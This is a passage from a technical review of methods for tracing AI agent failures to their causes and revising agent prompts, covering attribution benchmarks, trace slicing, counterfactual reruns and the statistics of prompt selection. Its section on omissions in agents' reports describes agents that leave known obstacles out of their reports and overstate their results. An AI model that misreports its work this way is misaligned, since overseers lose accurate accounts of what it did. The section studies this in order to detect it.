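Huang and colleagues argue that telling an agent where it failed, without correctly explaining why, gives it nothing useful to act on and may mislead it. The coding agent that edited the wrong copy of a file would gain nothing from a note that identified the edit as the mistake but attributed it to carelessness.

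Differences between the tasks could produce the same pattern. With Qwen3-32B, learning agents avoided 14% to 29% of mistakes in ALFWorld, depending on the method, and 51% to 65% in the science tasks. If models locate mistakes most easily in tasks where mistakes are hard to avoid, localisation will appear harmful even if it has no effect. Separate results for each task would help settle this. The answers also came from a separate test, apparently not from the notes the agents stored, so an agent may have had a good note after the model gave a bad answer, or the reverse.

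A lesson seemed to help less as more unrelated episodes followed it. These are the avoidance rates in text adventures when the earlier and later episodes were the same. The first agent learns nothing between episodes, the second rewrites its prompt and stores old episodes, and the third selects and condenses its memories.

| Method | 1 episode | 5 episodes | 10 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (no learning) | 23.3% | 32.1% | 8.3% |
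| EvoTest (prompt and stored episodes) | 48.1% | 40.9% | 16.7% |
| ReMem (condensed memories) | 37.0% | 35.7% | 36.4% |

Huang and colleagues attribute EvoTest's decline to forgetting. ReAct's rate also fell, though it retains nothing from earlier episodes to forget, so the tests after ten episodes were probably harder. Forgetting may still have contributed, since EvoTest's lead over ReAct shrank from 25 points to 8 while ReMem's rate stayed the same. Rates such as 8.3% and 16.7% correspond to one and two successes in twelve, so a few cases could change these comparisons.

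A correct diagnosis can also be too narrow to help. After one detective game, an agent wrote that the restaurant was a deadly trap and that it should visit the mayor's house first. This advice helps only if the agent plays the same game again. When the single earlier episode came from a different game, every learning method earned a lower average score than the agent that learned nothing, though some of the differences were small.

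### Explaining a mistake and then repeating it

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) had eight models write trick questions, each with a tempting wrong answer and one correct answer. The questions had to be new, so copying one from a published test counted as a failure. After a failure, the model explained what had gone wrong, wrote itself advice and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%.

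Much of that gain came from trying again. Models that retried without any advice did about as well as those given their own keywords or step-by-step instructions. A written explanation seemed to help a little more, but the difference was not significant for six of the eight models.

Of 567 failed retries, 484 (85.4%) fell into the same category of failure as the previous attempt. A few categories account for most failures, so many repeats would occur by chance. Weatherhead and colleagues estimate that random failures with the same mix of categories would repeat 74.7% of the time, about 11 points below the observed rate. Failed retries without advice repeated the category 88.8% of the time, and those with an explanation 84.4%, so the explanations may have prevented a few repeats.

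A model can state the right rule and fail to apply it. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, wrote that it must not copy from the published tests, then chose a well-known riddle about lily pads and wrongly claimed that the tests didn't include it. On the second attempt, it gave the same justification and submitted the same riddle.

Recognising an error and correcting it are separate abilities, and Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) measured each in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*. In one task, models chose which of four explanations matched a given answer to a mathematics question. When asked to reconsider, they changed wrong choices 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could detect their errors to some extent, but their accuracy barely changed.

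In a further test, Tao and colleagues told the models which choices were wrong. Guessing among the other three explanations would then be right 33.3% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large did worse than that, correcting only 16.8% and 17.1% of their errors, perhaps because they tended to stick with their first choice. GPT-4o corrected 33.4%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2% and DeepSeek-R1 41.3%. People who reconsidered their answers to the same task, without being told which were wrong, improved from 83% to 88% on average.

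These are mostly older models, although Tao and colleagues report a similar lack of improvement when GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 reconsider their answers. The models also had no new evidence, whereas a revising model usually has a trace, a score and perhaps an error message, so its task is easier in that respect. But an agent that receives only a score of 0 has about as much to go on as a model that is told only that its answer is wrong.

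### Locating planted errors

The first widely used benchmark in this area, *Who&When* (2025), contains 184 failures of multi-agent systems, and annotators labeled the agent and step responsible for each. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failures with planted errors, so annotators aren't needed to locate them. Its creators replayed part of a successful episode exactly, inserted an error, and let the episode continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the errors that turned success into failure.

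In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested three recent models on both benchmarks: GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The table gives the range of results when a model read the whole episode and answered in one go. Its second column covers 300 text episodes.

| What the model got right | Who&When | Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The exact step | 15–18% | 68–72% |
| The step, to within one | 46–47% | 79–83% |
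| The step, to within three | 61–73% | 89–92% |
| The kind of mistake | – | 26–28% |

Planted errors are probably easier to find because they stand out from an otherwise successful episode. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent episodes of Who&When Pro on the grounds that models have nearly solved them. On the older benchmark, accuracy rises from about 16% to 46% when answers that are one step off count as correct. This suggests that models often find the right part of the episode but choose a step next to the one the annotators blamed. That difference may not matter much for a prompt revision.

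In the last row, which matters more, the models found the planted step in about 70% of cases but named the right kind of mistake in little more than a quarter. A method that Deng and colleagues designed for the purpose raised the latter figure to between 34% and 41%. Some of the categories may overlap, so a model can explain a mistake well and still give it the wrong label. Even so, BenchTrace also suggests that knowing where an agent failed is easier than knowing what it did wrong.

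Using a larger model may not be enough to make the stated cause of failure match the real one. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that step accuracy on Who&When did not rise consistently with model size. On the shorter episodes, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse than one with 0.5 billion. On the longer episodes, proprietary models were only modestly better than much smaller open models.

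### What the newest models blame

The most recent test uses natural failures and takes the agent's own behaviour as the reference. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted a coding agent many times from different points in its failed attempts and counted how often it went on to succeed. In one repair to Matplotlib, a plotting library, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from just before step 6 and in none of 32 from just after it. Step 6 was an ordinary file search that led the agent to focus on the wrong part of the code.

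Four OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3) each read 47 failed attempts by Qwen3.6-27B and named the step with the first mistake, if they found one. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the step where the chance of success fell most. The models named a step in 162 answers, and at 107 of those steps (66%) the chance of success did not measurably fall. With a weaker agent, that share was 63%.

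The models also read ten successful attempts without knowing that they had succeeded. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported a mistake in eight of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5 and three for o3. These reports may be correct, since an agent can make a mistake and later fix it. But a revising model that reports mistakes this often will produce advice about steps that did no harm. Claude Opus 5.5, which followed the procedure for human annotators, reported no mistakes in the ten successes, and a human annotator reported one. Neither did much better at finding the harmful step. Of the steps they named that Shen and colleagues had tested, 9 of Claude's 12 and 5 of the human's 10 showed no fall.

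Models tend to identify the step where a wrong idea becomes visible as the cause of failure. The largest fall usually came early, at or before the agent's first edit in 35 of the 47 attempts. Edits were only 6% of the steps with the largest fall, but 31% of the steps the models identified. A prompt revision based on those answers would probably contain advice about editing, even though the agent had already misunderstood the problem while reading the code.

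The figure of 7 in 188 makes the models look worse than they are. In 30 of the 47 attempts, the chance of success declined gradually, so no single step caused most of the decline. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure, it recovered the exact step only 28% of the time. Many of the named steps also had only 16 restarts on either side, so a real fall of ten percentage points could easily be missed. Large falls are harder to miss, and only 4 of the 95 distinct steps they tested had a fall of 20 points or more. The two GPT-6 models did better than chance. On average, the steps within one position of the step they named accounted for 16% of the total loss, against 4% for a step chosen at random.

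The restarts also miss mistakes that the agent makes in every attempt, because they compare a step with what the same agent would usually do at that point. These mistakes matter a great deal for prompts. If the refund agent always ignores the second page, its chance of success is low from the beginning and doesn't fall when it ignores the page again. A person revising the prompt would still call the ignored page the root cause. A model could therefore be right about what the prompt needs even if it names a step where the chance of success doesn't measurably fall.

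Models may do better when the question is less precise and they can check their answers. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang asked whether a failure was the agent's fault or the result of a defective task, such as one with an ambiguous specification or a broken test. GPT-5.2 Codex, when it could run code in an isolated environment, came close to the level of agreement between people. This distinction is useful in itself, because a prompt should not be revised to compensate for a broken test.

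### Omissions in agents' reports

In all of these tests, the model had to find a cause. An agent may also know what went wrong and leave it out of its report. Suppose an agent has to update a shop's prices from a supplier's file that is missing. It writes in its reasoning that it will use last month's file instead, does so, and reports "Prices updated." The agent diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to report it. An agent that opened last month's file by mistake and never realised would have written the same report.

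OpenAI found similar omissions in its newest models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two of the company's tests, both models failed to mention obstacles such as a missing file more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made such omissions much rarer. This suggests that the models had often detected the obstacle, because an instruction can prompt an agent to report what it has detected but is less likely to make it detect what it missed.

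Agents can also make their results sound better than they are. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent one that human researchers had developed and the models had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and that both wrote reports overstating their results. A report alone doesn't reveal whether an overstatement comes from poor judgement or selective reporting.

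Either problem affects a summary that relies on the agent's own account, like those in *SWE Context Bench*. If the revising model receives only the price agent's closing paragraph, the episode looks like a success and the prompt stays the same. The trace contains the error message and the agent's decision to use the old file, so a summariser that reads the trace can catch the omission. Code that extracts failed commands and test results can catch it with less computation.

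However, better reporting won't fix a wrong diagnosis. The models in Shen and colleagues' experiment had the complete record of each attempt and still mostly named steps that made no measurable difference. A test of reporting should therefore put a known obstacle in the agent's way, confirm from the trace that the agent encountered it, and check whether the report mentions it. A test of diagnosis should supply the whole trace and check the stated cause against evidence independent of the model's explanation.

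## Methods for tracing a failure to its cause

In an example from *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes*, a planner writes a wrong parameter at step 5, which crashes a program at step 50. In a made-up version of that case, a refund agent has several modules, each a model call with its own prompt. The agent has to report the average refund in US dollars, along with a paragraph about customers' complaints.

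1. At step 5, the planner sets `currency = "US"`, but the database uses the code `USD`.
2. At step 20, the retrieval module searches for refunds with the currency `US`, finds none and saves an empty table.
3. From step 21 to step 49, the complaints module reads customer emails and writes its paragraph.
4. At step 50, the calculation module divides the total by the number of refunds, which is zero, and the program crashes.

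If a summary reports only the crash, the revising model will probably edit the calculation module's prompt, perhaps adding a rule to return zero when a table is empty. The next report would give an average refund of $0, an error that is harder to notice than a crash. A better edit would tell the planner to use the database's three-letter currency codes. Choosing which module to edit is a credit assignment problem, because the grader gives one score for all fifty steps.

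### Slicing a trace backwards

*From Noisy Traces to Root Causes*, published in July 2026, presents a system for this problem called STRACE. A revising model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the experiments, works through four phases:

1. Map the dependencies. The model reads the agent's source code and lists which modules affect which. In a data dependency, one module uses another's output. In a control dependency, one module decides whether another runs. The resulting list of links is the dependency graph.
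2. Mine the failures and choose traces. Code parses all the traces and calculates how often a task fails when a given module has an error. It also looks for loops and dead ends. The model then picks up to five modules where failures often surface, and up to five traces for each, covering different kinds of failure.
3. Slice each trace backwards. Starting at the step where the error surfaced, the model follows the dependencies back and drops every step that could not have influenced it. It reads the remaining steps and names the module that first went wrong.
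4. Revise that module's prompt. The model groups the slices by root-cause module and turns them into general rules, which it adds only to that module's instructions.

In the refund example, phase 1 would record that the calculation module uses the retrieval module's table, and that the retrieval module uses the planner's settings. Phase 2 would pick out the calculation module, because the crashes happen there. Phase 3 would trace back from step 50 to the table at step 20 and the currency code at step 5, dropping the complaints module's 29 steps. With less to read, the model should detect that the planner's code doesn't match the database. Phase 4 would add a rule about currency codes to the planner's prompt and leave the calculation module unchanged.

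A slice contains the steps that could have influenced the crash, and the model still has to choose among them by reading. STRACE's instructions tell the model that if one module picks another for a job and the job fails, it must blame the module that did the picking unless it can show that the other was at fault. They also warn the model that it has probably not traced the failures properly if it blames exactly the modules where they surfaced. In one case study, the model moved the blame upstream in 12 of 25 traces. This is weak evidence that the upstream modules were at fault, because the instructions told the model to expect that result.

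### Results for STRACE

The main tests used two benchmarks with long tasks. In WebArena, an agent running on GPT-4o completes tasks on simulated websites, such as a shop and a forum. In VeruSAGE-Bench, a system of 16 modules running on o4-mini writes proofs that parts of real Rust programs are correct. The test-set sizes in the table are derived from the published percentages.

| Method | WebArena (139 tasks) | VeruSAGE-Bench (106 tasks) |
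|---|---|---|
| Unrevised agent | 10.8% | 42.5% |
| Revision from summaries of full traces | 15.1% | 45.3% |
| GEPA | 16.5% | 47.2% |
| TextGrad, with full traces | 17.3% | – |
| STRACE | 23.7% | 58.5% |

STRACE solved 12 more tasks than the summary-based method on WebArena and 14 more on VeruSAGE-Bench. On HotpotQA, where traces are short, its lead was smaller (68.5% to 64.3%). These results suggest that summaries are a poor basis for revising agents with long traces, although each score apparently comes from a single revision run.

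A further experiment removed parts of STRACE and tested the revised agents on 50 tasks, of which the unrevised agent solved 24.

| Version | Tasks solved out of 50 | Cost of the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Full STRACE | 28 | $2.96 |
| No dependency graph | 24 | $5.10 |
| No selection of traces | 23 | $8.45 |
| No slicing, only the module where the error surfaced | 27 | $2.88 |
| No slicing, full traces | 27 | $5.93 |

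Slicing and root-cause isolation, the parts meant to separate causes from symptoms, together raised the score by one task. Even the larger differences are uncertain, because when the researchers added 10% more links to the graph at random, the score rose to 31, three tasks better than with the correct graph. The cost saving is clearer, since slices worked about as well as full traces at half the price. If slicing adds so little, the summary-based method probably fell behind for another reason, such as the choice of traces or the details its summaries left out.

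### Where slicing breaks

Slicing can miss a relevant step if the graph lacks a link. For example, if the retrieval module passes its table to the calculation module through a shared file, and the model misses this link when it reads the code, the search from step 50 never reaches step 5. When the researchers deleted a quarter of the links at random, STRACE solved only one task fewer. But a model may well miss a whole class of links, such as those that run through files, which could do more damage than random deletions.

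*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) handles missing links more cautiously. It starts from a user's complaint and gives each link in the graph a strength between 0 and 1. Each suspected step gets the score of its strongest chain of links to the complaint. A suspected step with no chain would score zero, so SIRCA gives it a fixed score of 0.12 if other signs point to it. SIRCA also lets the model propose an action that the agent should have taken but didn't, which a slice can't contain.

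If the failure is silent, as when the calculation module returns $0 instead of crashing, STRACE has no error to start from, so it starts from the last step. The final report uses both the average and the complaints paragraph, so the slice keeps nearly the whole trace.

The evidence needed to trace a silent failure may also be missing. *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (2026) examined 95 silent failures by agents that repair security flaws. When no intermediate versions of the code were available, the study's localisation method and a human annotator agreed least often about where the fault began, though there were few such cases.

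The WebArena agent has only one module, a model call repeated at each step with the same prompt, so STRACE's gain there must come from better traces or better rules rather than from choosing the right module to revise. Slicing may not shorten the traces of single-module agents. If an agent rereads its whole history at every step, as coding agents normally do, any earlier step could have influenced the error, so the slice includes all of them.

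### Corrections confined to one module

*NLPG* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also uses a graph of modules, but passes feedback backwards through it one module at a time, as TextGrad does. After a failure, a model called the critic starts with the last module and the evaluator's verdict. It reads the module's context and output, writes a correction for it, and sends feedback to the modules that supplied its input. In the refund example, the critic would find that the calculation module received an empty table, then that the retrieval module searched for a code the database doesn't use, and finally that the planner supplied that code.

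NLPG keeps a separate list of corrections for each module. When a module runs, it receives only the three or four corrections with the highest scores. A correction's score is roughly

(failed episodes that support it / all evaluated episodes that used the module) × the critic's confidence

If 6 of 40 episodes support the rule about currency codes and the critic's confidence is 0.8, the rule scores 0.12. This ranking favours common failures. It can also underrate a correction that the critic words in two different ways, because the system groups corrections by their text.

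With Qwen3 8B, NLPG scored 73.7% on HotpotQA, 44.0% on IFBench and 59.3% on HoVer, for an average of 59.0%, against 51.1% for GEPA. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it averaged 63.3%, against 57.8% for GEPA and 59.4% for GEPA with its Merge step. The comparison may not be entirely fair, because the GEPA scores match those published by Agrawal and colleagues. NLPG was tested on 150 IFBench examples, but a single pass-or-fail run on 150 examples can't produce GEPA's score of 38.61%. The nearest possible scores are 38.00% and 38.67%. The two methods were therefore probably evaluated with different test sets or scoring rules.

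Sorting corrections into separate lists seemed to help on IFBench, where removing this feature lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, or five examples. But NLPG sorts IFBench corrections by type of instruction, such as a length limit, not by module, so the result doesn't show whether confining a correction to one module helps. HotpotQA and HoVer would test that better because their systems have several modules.

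### Changing a step and rerunning the episode

STRACE and NLPG both rely on a model's reading of the trace. A more direct test in the refund example would be to restore the agent to step 5, replace `US` with `USD`, and let it continue. This change can expose a mistake the agent makes every time, which the restarts in Shen and colleagues' experiment could not do because they only repeated the agent's usual behaviour.

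Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, automated such tests for teams of agents in which an orchestrator makes plans and gives the other agents instructions. Their system works as follows:

1. A model divides the episode into separate attempts, each beginning when the orchestrator makes a new plan.
2. For each attempt, it names a suspected step and explains the suspicion.
3. It rewrites the plan or the instruction at that step.
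4. The system restores the agents to that point, makes the change and lets them continue. It does this three times.

A diagnosis is validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. If fewer succeed, but the agents carried out the change in at least two reruns, the result depends on whether those reruns made clear progress. The diagnosis is partly validated if they did and refuted if they didn't. All other results are inconclusive, usually because the agents didn't follow the new instruction. This table shows the results for GPT-4o on AssistantBench and GAIA, two sets of questions that require online research.

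| Tasks | Diagnoses tested | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, mixed levels | 99 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

In one refuted case, the model had blamed the web agent for failing to find a data file that it had already opened. The system told the agent to open the file, but the reruns still failed. In an inconclusive case, the web agent was told to go straight to the bottom of a page but had no tool for doing so. Ma and colleagues then added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDFs, and DoVer could then repair three previously inconclusive cases. An inconclusive test can therefore be a sign that the agent lacks a tool, which no change to the prompt would supply.

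"Validated" is too strong for some of these diagnoses, because the main experiments included no unchanged reruns. An agent that succeeds in 30% of unchanged reruns would succeed in at least two of three 22% of the time (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³). On the two harder sets, the agents had initially solved only 5 of 57 tasks, so luck probably explains few of the validated diagnoses. On the easiest GAIA level, they had solved 19 of 45, so luck could explain more. A clearer instruction may also make an episode succeed even if the original fault lay elsewhere.

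*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of a rerun to improve the diagnosis. A model names a step as the suspected cause, and the system replays the episode with a repair based on that diagnosis. If the replay succeeds, the model compares the two runs to settle on a final diagnosis. On four benchmarks, REFLECT located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same model for diagnosis.

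REFLECT also had controls that DoVer lacked, including a placebo message and a repair at the wrong step (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*). If either control rescues the agent as often as the real repair does, the rerun is no evidence for the diagnosis.

*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives a revising model similar tests as tools. One tool replays a failed episode to check that the failure recurs. Another removes or replaces a suspected step and replays the rest. The system also shortens traces without a dependency graph. It reruns subsets of a trace's steps and keeps a small subset that still produces the same error, which cut the median failed trace from 129 steps to 8.

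Wang and colleagues also prove that rereading a trace can't replace such tests. Suppose a failure has two possible causes, with probabilities λ and 1 − λ, and each needs a different repair. Let β measure how similar the evidence looks under the two causes, from 0 if it reveals the cause to 1 if it looks the same either way. A model that only rereads the evidence will choose the wrong repair with probability of at least

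λ(1 − λ)β²

If the causes are equally likely and β is 0.8, this comes to 16%, however capable the model is. New checks can reduce the error. After n checks, the best possible reader errs with probability of at most

½ × β × ρ₁ × … × ρₙ

where each ρ measures how similar that check's result would look under the two causes. Three checks with ρ = 0.5 bring this limit down to 5%. The theorem does not say how well a real model will interpret the results.

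### The argument for executed counterfactuals

Pakhomov and Nijkamp, who work at Salesforce, argued in November 2026 that researchers should not attribute an agent's failure to its history without evidence from such reruns. Their argument has four premises:

1. If an agent failed because of something in its history, it would have behaved differently with a different history. Researchers already define causes this way. The decisive step in Who&When, for example, is the earliest one whose correction would have led to success.
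2. A finished trace records only what happened, so a judge who reads it can't distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure.
3. To get the missing evidence, researchers have to restore the agent partway through the episode, change only the suspected part of its history, and let the same agent continue.
4. This comparison is informative only if a restored agent behaves like the original when its history is unchanged. Researchers have to measure whether it does.

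They conclude that a claim about a past episode needs either an executed test of that episode or a method that researchers have validated against executed tests.

The second premise is the easiest to dispute, because a judge may know more than the trace contains. In the refund example, ordinary code runs the search, and an engineer who reads that code can tell that `US` will match nothing. The premise is much stronger when a model decides the next step, because nobody can tell from a trace whether the planner would have written `USD` if an earlier message had been missing.

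SIRCA relies on the kind of judgement that Pakhomov and Nijkamp distrust. A model proposes up to four repairs and estimates, without running any of them, whether each would resolve the complaint with few changes. This takes little compute and avoids the practical problems of reruns. On the two parts of Who&When, SIRCA's accuracy in locating root causes was 37% and 14% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best competing method. But those scores measure agreement with annotators. To meet Pakhomov and Nijkamp's standard, Jiang, Lin and colleagues would have to show that SIRCA's answers also agree with executed tests.

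Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four kinds of change to a history, shown here with the refund agent.

| Change | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repair an error | Replace `US` with `USD` in the planner's message | Whether the error mattered |
| Change the source | Present the same wrong code as an instruction from the user | Whether the agent treats its own statements differently |
| Substitute neutral text of the same length | Replace the customer emails with filler | Whether the content mattered or only the length |
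| Insert an error | Put `US` into an episode that succeeded | Whether the error is enough to cause a failure |

The apparent source of an error can strongly affect whether a model corrects it. In one cited experiment, models explicitly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or stored memory than when it appeared in their own reasoning.

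The timing of the change matters too. If an experimenter corrects the planner's message just before step 50, the saved table is still empty and the program still crashes, so the test wrongly rules out the planner as the cause. To measure the full effect of the error, the experimenter has to restart the agent from a point before the error affected the data.

### The proposed reporting standard

Under the proposed standard, a researcher who blames a failure on an agent's history would report evidence for the claim and a replay certificate. The evidence would come either from reruns with the suspected item removed, replaced or attributed to another source, or from a validated method with known error rates. The replay certificate measures how closely restored episodes match the original when their history is unchanged. Some claims require a match at every step, while others require only that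 restored and original agents perform equally well on average, within a margin the researcher sets in advance.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed why the certificate is needed by testing a simulated environment in which tools fail at random. They saved the environment at 24 points, restored five copies from each, and compared the copies with the original run. Copies from the same point always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

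The copies contained the right data, but the saved state left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Saving that position removed every difference. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed the problem.

A fixed script, not a language model, chose the actions in this experiment, and the final grade never changed, so the experiment doesn't show how much such differences matter for real agents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that neither DoVer nor REFLECT reports a measurement of this kind. They have designed a larger experiment that would meet their own standard but have not run it.

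### Randomness, cost and irreversible actions

Even a perfectly restored agent may act differently on each rerun. If a repair raises the chance of success from 30% to 60%, a researcher needs about 42 reruns with the repair and 42 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. With only three reruns, DoVer can detect only very large effects.

*Before the Fall* describes a test that compares an agent's chance of failure partway through an episode with its chance from the start. Of 25 natural failures, 13 had a point after which failure became more likely. In another five, the agent was already likely to fail at the start, so no later step was to blame. The remaining seven gave unstable results.

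Fixing the seed for a model's random choices may not make its responses reproducible if an outside company runs the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model, and none of four comparable responses matched the original. On a system they controlled, all 34 matched.

At half a million tokens per attempt, roughly the average in Agentic Harness Engineering, 84 full attempts would use 42 million tokens. At $8 per million, testing one diagnosis would cost $336 before any discount for repeated text, whereas a whole STRACE revision cost about $3. Restarting partway through or shortening the trace reduces the cost. It makes sense to use slicing or reading to choose a few suspected causes, and to save reruns for failures that recur often enough to justify a new instruction.

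If the refund agent has already paid a customer or sent an email, a rerun might repeat the action, which can't be undone. A designer can replace the real tools with recorded responses, but the recording covers only the calls the agent made the first time, and an agent with a corrected plan will probably make different ones. A simulated environment avoids this problem if the designer can restore it reliably. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored the database files in one simulator, the program kept using the data in memory without any warning.

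Designers also have to prepare for reruns before a failure happens. Ma and colleagues could not rerun the published traces in Who&When, because the logs contained the agents' messages but not the state of the system. They had to collect new failures and save the state at every step.

### Failures with more than one cause

Sometimes any one of several repairs would prevent a failure. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 GAIA episodes from Who&When and judged the annotators' choice of step uncertain in 14. In nine of those, the agents had tried several plans, and each plan could fail at its own step. In the refund example, the planner could use the right code, or the retrieval module could look up the valid codes before it searches. Reruns would support both repairs, so they wouldn't show which prompt to edit. The planner made the earlier mistake, but a designer might prefer to edit the retrieval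 module, because a check there would catch bad codes from any source.

The opposite problem arises when two faults are each enough to cause the failure. Suppose the calculation module also has a bug that makes it crash on any table. The run still fails if only the currency code is corrected or only the bug is fixed, so someone who tests each correction separately would wrongly conclude that neither fault caused the failure. Only a rerun with both corrections succeeds.

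Testing every combination of k suspects takes 2ᵏ − 1 experiments, which is 31 for five suspects. SIRCA reduces this number by letting a model propose repairs that cover several steps at once. A measure of partial progress, like the one in DoVer, can also help. For example, with the right currency code, the agent would still crash at step 50, but the table would no longer be empty.

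## Testing a revised prompt before keeping it

Rerunning an episode with one step changed can test a diagnosis, but most loops test only the new prompt. They keep it if it scores higher and discard it otherwise, so a loop can raise the agent's score even when its diagnoses are wrong. Suppose the refund agent keeps reading only the first page of results, and the revising model adds "The server hides later records for security reasons, so request every page" to the prompt. The explanation is false, but the agent now requests every page and its score rises, so the loop keeps the prompt with the false explanation in it.

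A higher score is therefore compatible with three situations:

- The diagnosis was right, and the edit helped.
- The diagnosis was wrong, but the edit helped anyway.
- The edit made no difference, and the score rose by chance.

Even when more runs rule out chance, the diagnosis behind a revision may still be wrong. Melcer and colleagues tested each section of one prompt separately and traced its high accuracy to a section with the false rule that logic puzzles always have definite answers.

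On the same puzzles, Melcer and colleagues had the revising model write five versions of each revision and kept the best one if it beat the old prompt. This worked significantly better than adopting every revision untested. When the model wrote only one version, testing it brought no significant improvement. The benefit therefore seems to have come mostly from finding a good prompt among several, and less from blocking bad ones.

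### From the minibatch to held-out tasks

A careful loop has up to four safeguards:

1. Rerun the minibatch. The system tries the new prompt on the tasks that prompted the revision. This is cheap, but the revising model has read those tasks and may have copied their answers into the prompt.
2. Score the survivors on a validation set, which the revising model hasn't read. GEPA does this for every revision that passes the minibatch test. *Explore More, Validate Less* describes a 2026 variant that lets revisions produce further revisions after the minibatch test alone, and runs full validation only once the pool is complete.
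3. Test the winner on held-out tasks, which played no part in writing or choosing the prompt. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the updated agent and a frozen copy of the old one on these tasks under matched conditions.
4. Keep the old version, and roll back if later results get worse.

The old agent should also get the same amount of computation. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares harness revision with using the same amount of computation for extra attempts and finds no consistent advantage for revision.

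### How noisy a score is

If an agent passes a share p of tasks, the standard error of its score on n tasks is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At a 50% pass rate, the standard error of a score is 11.2 percentage points on 20 tasks and 2.2 points on 500. A five-point gain on 20 tasks means passing one more task, which is weak evidence of improvement. The difference between two independent scores has a larger standard error, 15.8 points on 20 tasks and 3.2 on 500. Reliably detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take about 1,560 independent runs of each prompt.

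Running the original and revised prompts on the same tasks makes the comparison less noisy, because neither prompt can get an easier set. Repeating each task also helps, but 20 tasks may still be unrepresentative however many times the agent attempts them.

GEPA's minibatch test uses only three tasks. If the agent passes each task half the time, a revision that doesn't change that rate will still beat the old prompt 34% of the time. A revision that raises the rate to 60% will beat the old prompt 44% of the time, and one that lowers it to 40% will do so 25% of the time.

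Testing a prompt on a large set of examples evaluates only that prompt, and another search may produce a better or worse one. Chen and colleagues ran five pairs of searches with AdaGEPA and GEPA on HoVer, then tested the resulting prompts on the same 253 examples. Halfway through the budget, AdaGEPA's results ranged from 9.9 points behind GEPA's to 17.4 points ahead, so a study with only one pair could have reported either figure.

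### Why the winning score is too high

A loop that tests many prompts and keeps the one with the highest score tends to pick a prompt that got lucky. Suppose ten prompts all have a true pass rate of 50%. The highest score among them will average about 67% on 20 validation tasks and about 53% on 500. In both cases, the selected prompt would average 50% on new tasks.

Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, tried nine ways of revising a prompt for Qwen3.5-9B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Eight produced a new prompt, and these gained 4.0 to 7.3 points on 150 validation questions. On 150 held-out questions, all eight scored below the original prompt, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Each loss is small enough to be noise, but the validation gains clearly did not carry over to the held-out questions.

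### A two-model study of GEPA and SkillOpt

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether two methods, GEPA and SkillOpt, improve models that already reason before they answer. SkillOpt revises a document of advice that the model reads with its prompt. It makes up to four edits at a time and keeps them only if the score on a separate selection set rises.

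The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the revisions. Both methods started from one-line prompts, and the researchers also tested a prompt written by hand. The scores below come from 500 held-out HotpotQA questions and 250 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. HotpotQA scores measure word overlap with the correct answer.

| Benchmark | Model | One-line prompt | GEPA | SkillOpt | Hand-written |
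|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | DeepSeek | 81.5% | 80.9% | 75.3% | 79.4% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen | 82.2% | 82.2% | 78.9% | 79.7% |
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek | 85.2% | 90.8% | 85.6% | 87.2% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen | 82.8% | 90.4% | 86.4% | 86.8% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, four of the eight effects of GEPA and SkillOpt were statistically significant. GEPA helped both models on MATH-500, and SkillOpt harmed both on HotpotQA. GEPA's result for Qwen on HotpotQA equals the baseline because the search found nothing better and returned the original prompt.

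Giummarra and colleagues also estimated how large a validation gain luck alone would produce. To simulate a candidate, they took the score differences between the old and new prompts on each task, subtracted the average gain, and flipped signs at random. They simulated as many candidates as the method had tested and kept the best one. This table shows the results for DeepSeek, in points. The GEPA rows use a combined score that also rewards correct formatting and completed calls.

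| Search | Validation gain | Median gain from luck | Luck exceeds this 5% of the time | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
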